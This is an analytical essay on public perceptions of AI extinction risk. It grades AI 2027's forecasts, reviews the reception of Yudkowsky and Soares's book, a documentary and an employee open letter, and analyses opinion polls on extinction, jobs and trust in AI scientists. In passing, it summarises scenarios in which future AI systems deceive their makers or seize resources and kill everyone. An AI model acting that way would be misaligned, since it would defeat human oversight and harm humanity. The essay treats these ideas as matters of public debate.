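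Even careful readers could take different warnings from AI 2027. Some people who share the team's fears complain that many readers came away worried about losing to China, the same worry that drives OpenBrain to take risks in the story. jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* discusses whether such a forecast could be self-fulfilling. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander complained that many people had missed the research supplements, which he thought turned a "cool story" into a serious contribution. Readers who missed them could judge only whether the story seemed realistic.

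### How the 2025 predictions turned out

Because the scenario gives dates, readers can check some of its predictions. When the team wrote it, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software bugs, was 72%. The team predicted 85% by the middle of 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the actual best score as 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. By the end of the year the best score was 81%, still below the mid-year prediction.

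Readers can see that this prediction was badly wrong without knowing any computer science, but it was one of the scenario's worst. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation was $500 billion in October 2025, a level that companies in the scenario reach in June. Combining the quantitative predictions, the team estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

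That overall figure depends on choices about averaging that most readers couldn't make for themselves. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged within categories first. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The team chose the method that made its predictions look worse, which is some evidence of honesty.

Another result depends on what counts as the prediction. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the team's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in a graph the team had published with an error in it. The forecast would therefore look about right to someone who had studied the model but much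 too aggressive to someone who had saved the graph.

The grades for the story's other claims are less firm. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the team now thinks the real leader is at most two months ahead. A reader commented that the team had not named the leader and asked how the team could grade itself. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, people who follow AI closely argued over the meaning of a 17% figure for the speed-up of AI research. One explained that the figure was low mostly because the forecasters had revised their estimate of the starting point.

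Other forecasters also overestimated AI's test scores. Those in a survey cited by Kokotajlo's team predicted a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% for the end of 2025, and they underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which the review *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. So the team's mistake on SWE-bench doesn't show that people who fear catastrophe are worse forecasters than everyone else.

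By February 2026 a fair-minded reader could conclude that the team had predicted the direction of events correctly but expected them too soon. Assuming events moved at 65% of the scenario's pace, the team estimated that the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. A two-year delay would do little to reassure readers who believe the scenario's ending.

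The grades don't show whether the ending is right, because they cover 2025, when OpenBrain's systems are still useful assistants. The story becomes a catastrophe only when later systems deceive their makers. One of Alexander's less exact predictions is more relevant here. He expected AI to scare people with hacking before it scared them with bioterrorism, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits that well.

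The team also invited sceptics to bet. Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not meet the team's definition of a superhuman programmer by the end of 2028, and the two sides agreed on a judge. The public doesn't have to interpret the outcome of a bet like this, but betting doesn't work for predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect.

Some sceptics have also made dated predictions. The blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecasts that by the end of 2027 "nothing particularly scary happens" and AI is still not meaningfully improving itself. The blogger set no threshold for "scary", so the forecast will be hard to score, as the July attack shows.

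### Parables and a blunt title

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superhuman AI would kill everyone, whoever built it. This is a stronger claim than *AI 2027* makes, though they don't predict when it would happen. They reason that companies train AI systems rather than design them, so nobody can know what goals a superhuman system would end up with. They think its goals would probably have nothing to do with people, and that it would use the resources people need to live. They conclude that every country must stop trying to build one.

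*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opens its chapters with parables. In one, alien birds debate the correct number of stones in a nest, which suggests that values can seem obvious to one species and arbitrary to another. In another, Aztec warriors who know nothing of guns can't imagine how a few strangers could defeat them. A parable can make an unfamiliar idea easy to grasp, but it is not evidence that AI resembles the birds or the strangers.

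Much of the book's authority comes from other people. *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who calls it the most important book of the decade, and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the American central bank who won a Nobel Prize for research on banks, who calls it "clearly written and compelling". The publisher's description of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Apple Books begins with the hundreds of experts who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Those experts agreed only that the risk should be a global priority, but a reader could easily assume they had endorsed the claim in the book's title.

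According to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* list for print and electronic non-fiction and eighth for hardcovers. These ranks don't show how many copies were sold, and they can reflect organised support, since shops usually count advance orders as first-week sales. In *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, posted a month before publication, peterbarnett (2025) encouraged forum members to order early. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares also work.

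By March 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had 5,301 ratings on Goodreads, a site where readers review books. Of these, 73% gave four or five stars and 9% gave one or two. People who buy a book with this title are more likely than others to find the subject plausible, so the ratings don't represent the public.

The written reviews also show that a good rating does not always mean agreement. One reader gave the book five stars and found Yudkowsky very convincing, but admitted to being sceptical of him. The reader concluded that people should take AI safety seriously if Yudkowsky is "even 2% correct". The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen recommended the book despite "significant holes" in its argument, partly because he thought the case for building superintelligence was much weaker than the book's argument.

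The stories helped some readers and put off others. One reviewer said much of the book was over her head but that she "definitely understood the hypothetical scenarios". Another, with over thirty years in AI, objected that the book rested its proof entirely on fictional thought experiments and left out the misuse of existing systems. A third thought the book conflated two claims. This reader wrote that building an indifferent or angry god would obviously be bad, but that the hard part is showing that today's research leads to one.

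A sceptical reader of Yudkowsky and Soares's book discussed its argument with ChatGPT and thought he had found an objection, that a superintelligence could leave Earth alone and use the rest of the solar system. When he reread the book, he found that Yudkowsky and Soares had answered it. They compare the superintelligence to a billionaire asked to give up a tiny part of his fortune to save a threatened culture, and are confident that he would refuse. The reader wondered whether this comparison revealed more about billionaires than about superintelligence. He was following objections and replies, as Goldman recommends, but with help from ChatGPT, a product of the industry under discussion.

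Professional critics disagreed just as much. Adam Becker, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for *The Atlantic*, wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares were sincere but "just wrong" and had made no scientific case. Paul Wood in *The Spectator* called it an important book. Transformer's *Book Review* accepted that the book should be a wake-up call but found it a chore to read. A critic quoted in Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025) thought its parables "sometimes read like gibberish".

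Some of the disappointment came from people who already feared AI. One blogger wanted a clear account of how modern systems work and why safety research might fail, and wrote in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book lacked one. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a disagreement over tactics that underlies such complaints. More moderate campaigners think a cautious tone keeps governments and universities listening, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messages and might respond to a blunt one. Star ratings can't show which side is right, because they leave out people put off by the title. Researchers learned more at a Harvard event on the book, where they asked the audience about the risk before and after.

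### A documentary with almost everyone in it

Yudkowsky also appears in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in American cinemas in March 2026. Its co-director Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for an earlier documentary, is about to become a father and asks experts whether it is a good time to have a child. He stands in for the lay viewer. The film's authority comes from its interviewees, who include Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Film Festival Today's *SXSW Review* (2026) also lists Bender and Karen Hao, a journalist who covers AI, and notes that it can be hard to keep track of who is speaking.

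The film-makers do not settle how large the danger is. TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity* reports that when Roher asked Altman to reassure him that all would be well, Altman said, "That is impossible." The film-makers end by arguing for international coordination, more openness from companies, legal accountability and rules that can adapt. A supporter of the present-harms position could accept most of these proposals.

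The Numbers' *The AI Doc* reports that the film took $646,020 from 786 cinemas on its opening weekend and $1,271,825 after two weeks. At $12 a ticket, that is about 70 people per cinema on the first weekend and a little over 100,000 people in total after two weeks. By comparison, TheWrap's *'You Can See Everything' Earns Largest Doc Opening in 13 Years* reports that a documentary about the convicted fraudster Elizabeth Holmes took an estimated $15 million from 855 cinemas on its opening weekend in 2026. The box-office total for *The AI Doc* excludes everyone who rented or streamed it at home from April onwards, so its full audience may be much larger.

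On Rotten Tomatoes, 89% of 53 critics reviewed *The AI Doc* positively, as did 87% of more than a hundred viewers whose ticket purchases the site had verified. Viewers' comments show that these ratings are a poor guide to their beliefs. One viewer praised the film's realism and was worried about the future. Another was "pretty sure there is nothing to fear about AI" after watching it. A third complained that it never explained how the systems work and asked company heads easy questions.

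The critics also disagreed about whom to trust. In RogerEbert.com's *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, the critic was impressed that people who "know way more" than the rest of us expect their children not to reach high school. TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) objected that the film gave both sides equal credence, barely addressed the company heads' financial interest, and ignored the use of artists' work without permission, a present harm that affects film-makers directly.

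The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The AI Doc Your Questions Answered* (2026) calls the film "a great place to start" and offers viewers a guide with more explanation. An undecided viewer who looks for answers online may therefore get them from one of the most pessimistic organisations in the field.

### Lists of names from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who fears extinction from AI, reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warn of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They say no company or country can easily slow down alone, and ask the American government to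 support an international effort to build tools for setting the pace of development.

The AI workers who signed the letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the tools were for use "if it ever becomes necessary". The headline of CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) left out that condition, much as headlines in 2023 had strengthened the statement on extinction. The letter doesn't mention extinction, so a person could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely.

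As with the 2023 statement, most of the letter's influence came from who signed it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signatories. According to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 867 of the first 1,134 signatories gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous. Willison later counted 1,324. Over 50,000 people had signed a 2025 letter against superintelligence, described in Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, but anyone could sign that one. The employees' letter has fewer signatories, but they are more relevant to the subject. Neither list shows how many people read the text and declined to sign.

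It is also unclear how independent the signatures are. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language. Employees risk less by signing a letter their employer supports, so their signatures are weaker evidence of conviction than a resignation like Coxon's. But the companies' support makes action more likely.

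In an argument on the technology forum Hacker News, one reader thought that a public statement from people inside the companies was a reason to consider the danger carefully, since most earlier technological panics had come from people who didn't understand the technology. Someone also pointed out that limits on almost any technology protect the firms already selling it. Both points can be true without settling whether the danger is real.

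Officials and executives soon took up the letter's language. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called recent AI behaviour a "warning shot" and urged the companies to pace development together. The employees had instead asked the government to act, because companies couldn't slow down alone.

Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with him and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Amodei's authority comes from running one of the companies he wants to restrain. That position makes him well informed but also exposes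 him to the charge that his warnings are marketing. Unlike a signature on an open letter, Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators is something the public can check.

### Debunking and case files

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make that charge against the whole industry in *The AI Con*, published in May 2025. They argue that "AI" is a marketing label for different technologies, that companies exaggerate what the technologies can do, and that people who predict doom repeat the exaggeration. Hanna used to work at Google and is now research director at the institute Gebru founded, so the book also has an insider's authority.

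Much of Bender and Hanna's evidence comes from cases in which people were harmed by the way employers, public services or publishers used AI. Readers can check these cases in news reports or court records, which they can't do with a parable about birds. But the cases don't show how often AI systems fail or whether more capable systems would be dangerous. Bender and Hanna also teach readers to question a company's claims, for example by asking how it tested a product and who benefits from it. These questions remain useful when products change, whereas a claim that chatbots can't do something may soon be out of date.

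Sceptics also have a documentary, *Ghost in the Machine* (2026). Sundance Institute's *"Ghost in the Machine" Is a Documentary* reports that its director, Valerie Veatch, concludes that artificial intelligence is nothing more than a marketing tagline. She shows the computer scientist John McCarthy explaining that he and his colleagues coined the term to describe their work to potential funders. This is good evidence about the origin of the name, but a technology can be powerful even if its name was invented for funders. The article calls the film an "urgent technological horror story", so supporters of the sceptics also use fear to promote films.

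Marcus used a narrower kind of debunking in his September 2026 reply to the television journalist Anderson Cooper. He trusted Coxon's account of what Coxon's colleagues believe, but not Coxon's view on extinction. Readers can follow this distinction without technical knowledge and without deciding whether Coxon is honest. It doesn't settle how worried they should be, because fear among well-informed people is still some evidence of danger.

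Less than two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, another Princeton computer scientist, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, a full alternative to the catastrophic-risk position. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs. If AI spreads as slowly, societies will have time to find and fix problems as they appear.

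The analogy has a gap, because an AI system can attack a company that hasn't adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that ordinary security can limit such attacks. Their forecast is also harder to check than the one in *AI 2027*, since a slow transformation and the early years of a fast one can look alike.

In November 2025, members of the teams behind the two works wrote a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a system able to do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it came soon. They still disagreed about how soon it was likely to come. Lay readers could easily take the two works as opposites despite this common ground.

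## Surveys of what the public fears

Polls question a sample meant to resemble the whole population, so they can reach people whom book ratings and ticket sales leave out. In 2026 several pollsters asked Americans about human extinction, and the share who seemed to fear it ranged from about a quarter to nearly three quarters. Differences in the questions probably explain much of that range.

### What pollsters asked about extinction

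From 31 March to 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult American citizens how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Between 29 May and 3 June, the online magazine *The Argument* asked 3,008 registered voters about likelihood rather than concern. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

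Two more polls followed in September, when Coxon's warning was in the news. The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

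| Poll | Date in 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April | Concern that AI will end the human race | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | Whether AI is likely to cause extinction | 27% likely |
| Politico | 13–15 September | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 63% at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

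Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can be very concerned about it without calling it likely. The word "risk" is even vaguer, since two people who both see a moderate risk may have very different probabilities in mind. The headline of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) is correct only if one adds together Politico's three answers from "moderate" to "almost certain".

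YouGov and Quinnipiac both asked about concern, yet their results are 28 points apart. One reason is that 18% of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no opinion. Excluding the people who weren't sure raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 54%. Quinnipiac also asked about a weaker claim, that AI could potentially threaten human survival, while YouGov asked whether it will end the human race. News between April and September might explain the rest of the gap, but we can't tell by comparing answers to two different questions.

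Some changes to survey questions make little difference. In 2023 YouGov worried that its first question about extinction assumed AI could end humanity, and that an earlier question about pausing AI had made respondents fearful. It reworded the extinction question and dropped the one about pausing AI, but the result hardly changed. In the new version, 46% were concerned and 10% said it was impossible for AI to end humanity.

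The same question can also produce different results in different surveys. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) asked another American sample YouGov's question in 2023 and found 51.5% concerned, about five points more than YouGov had found. Their respondents came from different survey panels and answered 111 questions, many of them about whether AI systems can suffer or pose a threat. Either difference could explain the gap, so a gap of this size between two pollsters is weak evidence that opinion has changed.

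### Worry about present harms

In the spring 2026 survey, YouGov also asked about 15 other possible results of AI, showing each person a random ten. All 15 worried more people than extinction did. Misleading deepfakes and the loss of privacy each concerned 81% of those asked, a decline in human oversight of decisions concerned 80%, and the replacement of human jobs concerned 76%. The contrast is greater in the share who were *very* concerned, which was 63% for deepfakes and 18% for extinction.

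Fewer people (65%) worried about AI reinforcing society's biases, one of the harms that Bender stresses most, than about any other item. It also had the most respondents who weren't sure. The public therefore agrees with advocates of the present-harms position that AI's more ordinary dangers are worrying, but disagrees with them about which are worst. Bias may be harder to picture than a fake video, and people may not agree on what it is.

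Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% thought it would do so over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Quinnipiac's figure in March was 70%, and YouGov's was 64%, with 18% not sure.

Far fewer people have seen AI take over people's work than fear that it will. In the YouGov survey, 2% said they had lost a job, hours or pay because AI had taken over some of their work, and 74% said this had happened neither to them nor to anyone they knew. Among people with jobs, 36% were concerned that it would happen to them. Job loss counts as a present harm, but most people who worry about it are making a prediction, as are people who worry about extinction. Those who worry about job loss can at least base their prediction on earlier waves of automation.

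People also tend to fear humans misusing AI more than AI acting on its own. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own. These answers don't correspond to the two sides of the experts' argument, since the "rogue human" whom Lazar and colleagues described could also cause a catastrophe.

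### Agreeing with two opposite statements

Anthis and colleagues ran their AIMS survey several times. In the May to July 2023 round, they asked 1,099 American adults how far they agreed with a series of statements. Of these adults, 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and 57.2% agreed that "humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems".

These percentages add up to slightly more than 100, so at least 5% of respondents agreed with both statements. The overlap could be much larger. Someone could consistently agree with both, because people who fully control an AI system could use it to kill everyone. But probably few respondents had this in mind, and there is a simpler explanation.

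Acquiescence bias is the tendency of survey respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says. Some people agree out of politeness, and others because agreeing takes less thought than looking for an objection. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser demonstrated this in their 1981 book on survey questions. About 60% of the Americans in one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while about 57% of a similar group agreed that social conditions were more to blame.

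A simple model shows how much this could matter for extinction. Suppose a share *a* of respondents agree with everything, and a share *p* of the others really hold the view in the statement. Then:

agreement = a + (1 − a) × p

Nobody knows *a*, but it can't be larger than the agreement with the least popular statement in the survey. That statement, which supported granting legal rights to robots and AI systems, drew agreement from 26.8% of respondents. If all of them would have agreed with anything, *p* for extinction is (47.9 − 26.8) ÷ 73.2, or 29%. If none of them would have, *p* is 47.9%. On this model, between three and five in ten of the people who considered the extinction statement thought extinction likely.

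The model is too simple, because it assumes that some respondents always agree and the rest never agree without thinking. Acquiescence is probably stronger when a subject is unfamiliar, and few people have a settled view on whether AI will end humanity, so the true figure could be below 29%. *The Argument*'s 27% in 2026 is near the bottom of the range, but it comes from a different question, asked only of registered voters.

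Support for slowing AI down, however, changed little with the framing of the question. Anthis and colleagues asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, using a YouGov question that gave supporters' arguments, and 69.1% of respondents were in favour. When the question presented the critics' view instead, 65.9% were in favour. Americans may have firmer opinions about slowing AI down than about what would happen if it weren't slowed.

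### Why so few people put AI first

*The Argument* also asked voters to name their two most important issues, and only 6% chose AI. Twenty-five percent of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. In the headline, Jain attributes this to their not caring.

Since 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without naming AI as a priority, only about 2% both expected extinction and named AI. That is about 7% of the people who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else who named AI. These figures are rough because they come from rounded percentages, but expecting extinction seems to have made very little difference to voters' priorities.

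The catastrophic-risk position includes a claim about priority, so by this test only about one voter in fifty could hold it, and some of those may have named AI because of jobs. The test is equally strict for the present-harms position, since 6% is also the most that could have put AI's present harms first. A voter who is worried about AI and employment may have chosen the economy instead. Voters could also choose only two issues, so someone who can't pay the rent may have put the cost of living and health care ahead of AI and still be afraid of it.

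Other questions make it easy to support a priority. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that argues for stricter control of AI, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The statement calls for adding AI to a list of priorities, and voters could agree without choosing what to drop from the list. In the same poll, 76% thought AI could "eventually" pose a threat to humanity's existence, which a person can believe while expecting the danger to be far off.

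People worry more about some other dangers than about an AI catastrophe. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and AI ranked fifth by the share who were at least somewhat concerned. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues cite earlier work by Jamie Elsey and David Moss, who found that Americans worried more about concrete problems such as losing jobs than about existential risk.

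People may also rank dangers by likelihood or by severity, and extinction ranks very differently on the two. A voter who thinks AI has an 80% chance of disrupting the job market and a 5% chance of causing extinction will put jobs first by likelihood and extinction first by severity. Respondents who are asked about their "concern" each decide how to combine the two.

### Likelihood and severity

In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 396 registered American voters and 118 AI experts for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). Participants rated 18 scenarios, including monopolies, biased decisions, terrorist attacks, war between the United States and China, and extinction. For each scenario, they used one slider running from 0% to 100% to rate how likely it was "in the next decade or two", and another running from "negligible"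 to "catastrophic" to rate its impact on society.

Voters and experts both thought the existential scenarios (extinction, the collapse of civilization and an oppressive world government run by AI) were much less likely than economic or ethical harms such as lost jobs and lost privacy, but would do more damage. Their low perceived likelihood could explain why extinction ranks low in other polls, even if people aren't confused and do care.

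Extinction could still deserve high priority even if it is unlikely. Suppose a voter thinks disruption of the job market is 80% likely and extinction 5% likely, and scores their impact at 40 and 100 out of 100. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives 32 for jobs and 5 for extinction. But the scale stops at 100, so the voter can't record a belief that losing every human life would be thousands of times worse than a bad recession. People who hold the catastrophic-risk position usually believe this, and if they are right, extinction should score higher than job disruption.

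Voters generally rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did, and the gap in likelihood was especially clear for the existential scenarios. Voters also stood out in their fear of misuse, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that they can't tell which group is mistaken. Experts may play down dangers that their own work might cause, and voters may be more alarmed by subjects such as terrorism than the evidence justifies.

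The voters' ratings of different risks also tended to be correlated. For instance, those who thought AI likely to cause geopolitical trouble tended to think catastrophe likely too, while experts treated the two more independently. Voters may see how one disaster could lead to another. They may also have a general feeling about AI, good or bad, that affects all their answers.

These probabilities were quick guesses. The typical voter finished in about ten minutes, which leaves at most 17 seconds for each of the 36 sliders. Every slider started at zero, which may have pulled answers down. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers who had published machine-learning papers, and only 118 completed the survey, so the experts are not a reliable sample of their field.

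### How far the public and the experts disagree

The German comparison used a wider range of possible futures. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do, some hopeful and some frightening. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of whom lived in Germany. Each participant saw 15 of the statements and rated how likely each development was within ten years, how risky and useful it would be, and whether they would welcome it.

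On a scale from −100 to +100, the public's average rating for risk was 35 and the experts' was 19. For usefulness, the public's average was −5 and the experts' was 15. The experts thought the developments more likely overall (25 against 13), but the public gave higher likelihood ratings to some of the darkest statements, including "AI will destroy humanity" and "AI can no longer be controlled by humans".

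This agrees with the American result, but part of it may come from how people use rating scales. The public's average ratings for the 71 statements were closer together than the experts' ratings. Many people choose a middle answer when they don't know, so the public will tend to score above the experts on anything that experts consider very unlikely, even without especially fearing it. The comparison for any single statement is also imprecise, because each expert saw only 15 statements and so only about 25 experts rated each one.

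The experts were more pessimistic than the public about one present harm. They gave a higher rating to the statement that AI will prefer certain groups of people, which is close to what critics mean by bias. For its 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts in the United States in 2024. Just over half of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions, but the groups differed more on other questions. Of the adults, 51% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts, and 64% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts.

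In the American and German comparisons, the public is more likely than experts to expect catastrophe. The American public is also more pessimistic about jobs, but the difference between public and experts shrinks or reverses on bias. Lay people who expect extinction are drawing on more than the typical researcher's view. They may be listening to a few prominent researchers, distrust the companies, or feel a general unease about the technology.

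Brauner and colleagues found some support for the last of these. Among the public, people who thought AI riskier also tended to think it less useful (a correlation of −0.64), while among the experts the correlation was much weaker (−0.30). A technology can be both useful and dangerous, as the people who warn about advanced AI usually point out. If lay people find it hard to rate AI as both, they may give it a high score for danger partly because they dislike it.

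### Whether the summer of 2026 changed opinion

Coxon's warning, Amodei's essay and OpenAI's pause in training all came in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face in July. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Neither this poll nor Politico's from the same month can show whether these events made the public more worried, because each measured opinion only once.

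Concern had also been growing before the summer. In YouGov's polling, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race in 2023 and 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) then reported a rise since March of that year, and by April 2026 the figure was back up to 45%. Gallup found a similar fall and rise in the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good, from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

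Pew Research Center's series is flatter. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 38% were more concerned than excited in 2022, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2025 and 52% in the survey of 22–28 June 2026. The large jump came between 2022 and 2023, around the release of ChatGPT and perhaps the first open letters. Pew conducted the latest survey about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

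Worry about jobs seems to explain part of the recent rise in concern. Gallup found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, while the share who think it does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also links young people's growing wariness to jobs.

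A comparison that begins in 2024 or 2025 therefore mixes the effect of the summer with a trend that had already begun. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. YouGov's measure of concern was at its lowest in late 2024, so much of the increase in anger may have come well before July. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) ran two surveys much closer together, in February–March and June–July, but the second was too early to reflect the warnings of September.

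Quinnipiac offers the best comparison because it asked American adults the same question in March and September. The question was whether AI would do more good than harm or more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The share who said more harm was 55% in March and 53% in September, and the share who said more good was 34% both times.

EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026) reports that the March poll had 1,397 respondents and a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin for the difference between them is the square root of 3.3² + 3.3², or 4.7 points. The true change in the share expecting more harm was therefore probably between a seven-point fall and a three-point rise. The summer's events could have made a few more people pessimistic, too small an increase to measure with these polls, but a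 large swing is unlikely.

Quinnipiac's question was about daily life, which the incidents had little to do with. A person who uses a chatbot to plan meals might read about the attack on Hugging Face, become much more afraid of losing control of AI, and still expect the chatbot to do more good than harm at home. Opinion on extinction could therefore have changed a lot while answers to this question stayed the same.

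None of these polls asked the same question about extinction shortly before and after the summer. YouGov could still make a fair comparison by putting its spring question to a similar sample again, since that question got a result of 45% just over three months before the attack. A higher figure now would be good evidence that opinion had changed, though it would not show whether the attack, Coxon's warning or something else had caused the change.

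## Surveys of whom the public trusts on AI

Pollsters who ask about extinction seldom ask whose word people are relying on. Other surveys measure public trust in AI scientists, company heads, governments and the press, but the kind of trust they measure varies. For example, someone may trust a scientist to tell the truth about AI but not to build it safely.

### How Americans rate AI scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed ratings, drawn from surveys of a panel chosen to represent American adults. Panel members rated climate scientists in November 2023, and both AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 and February 2025. The last round had 1,716 participants.

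The survey has 13 items, which the researchers group into five factors. Scores run from 1 to 5, and a higher score is always more favourable, so a low score on unintended consequences means that many people expect them. Averaging the published item scores gives these results:

| Factor | What the items cover | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
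| Credibility | Being competent, being trustworthy, sharing the respondent's values | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Prudence | Avoiding unintended consequences, not cutting corners, not feeling superior | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Unbiasedness | Giving unbiased conclusions, overcoming one's own biases | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Self-correction | Catching mistakes, taking responsibility for them, preventing fraud | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
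| Benefit | Helping the country and people like the respondent | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

AI scientists had the lowest overall rating in both years. Walter and colleagues attribute this mainly to the prudence item on unintended consequences, where AI scientists scored 2.33 in 2025, their lowest score on any item.

The word "prudence" is a little misleading here, because people thought AI scientists only slightly more careless or arrogant than other scientists. AI scientists scored 2.80 for not cutting corners, compared with 2.91 for scientists in general, and 2.70 for not feeling superior, compared with 2.75. People did doubt that AI research would turn out as its makers intended.

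The emphasis on prudence also distracts from a problem with trust. All three groups of scientists scored lowest on prudence, but AI scientists trailed scientists in general by about twice as much on credibility and benefit as on prudence. The largest gap on any single item was for trustworthiness (2.97 for AI scientists against 3.56 for scientists in general), more than double the gap for competence (3.65 against 3.91). Americans seem to accept that AI scientists know their subject but are less sure of their honesty, and few think AI scientists share their values (2.67).

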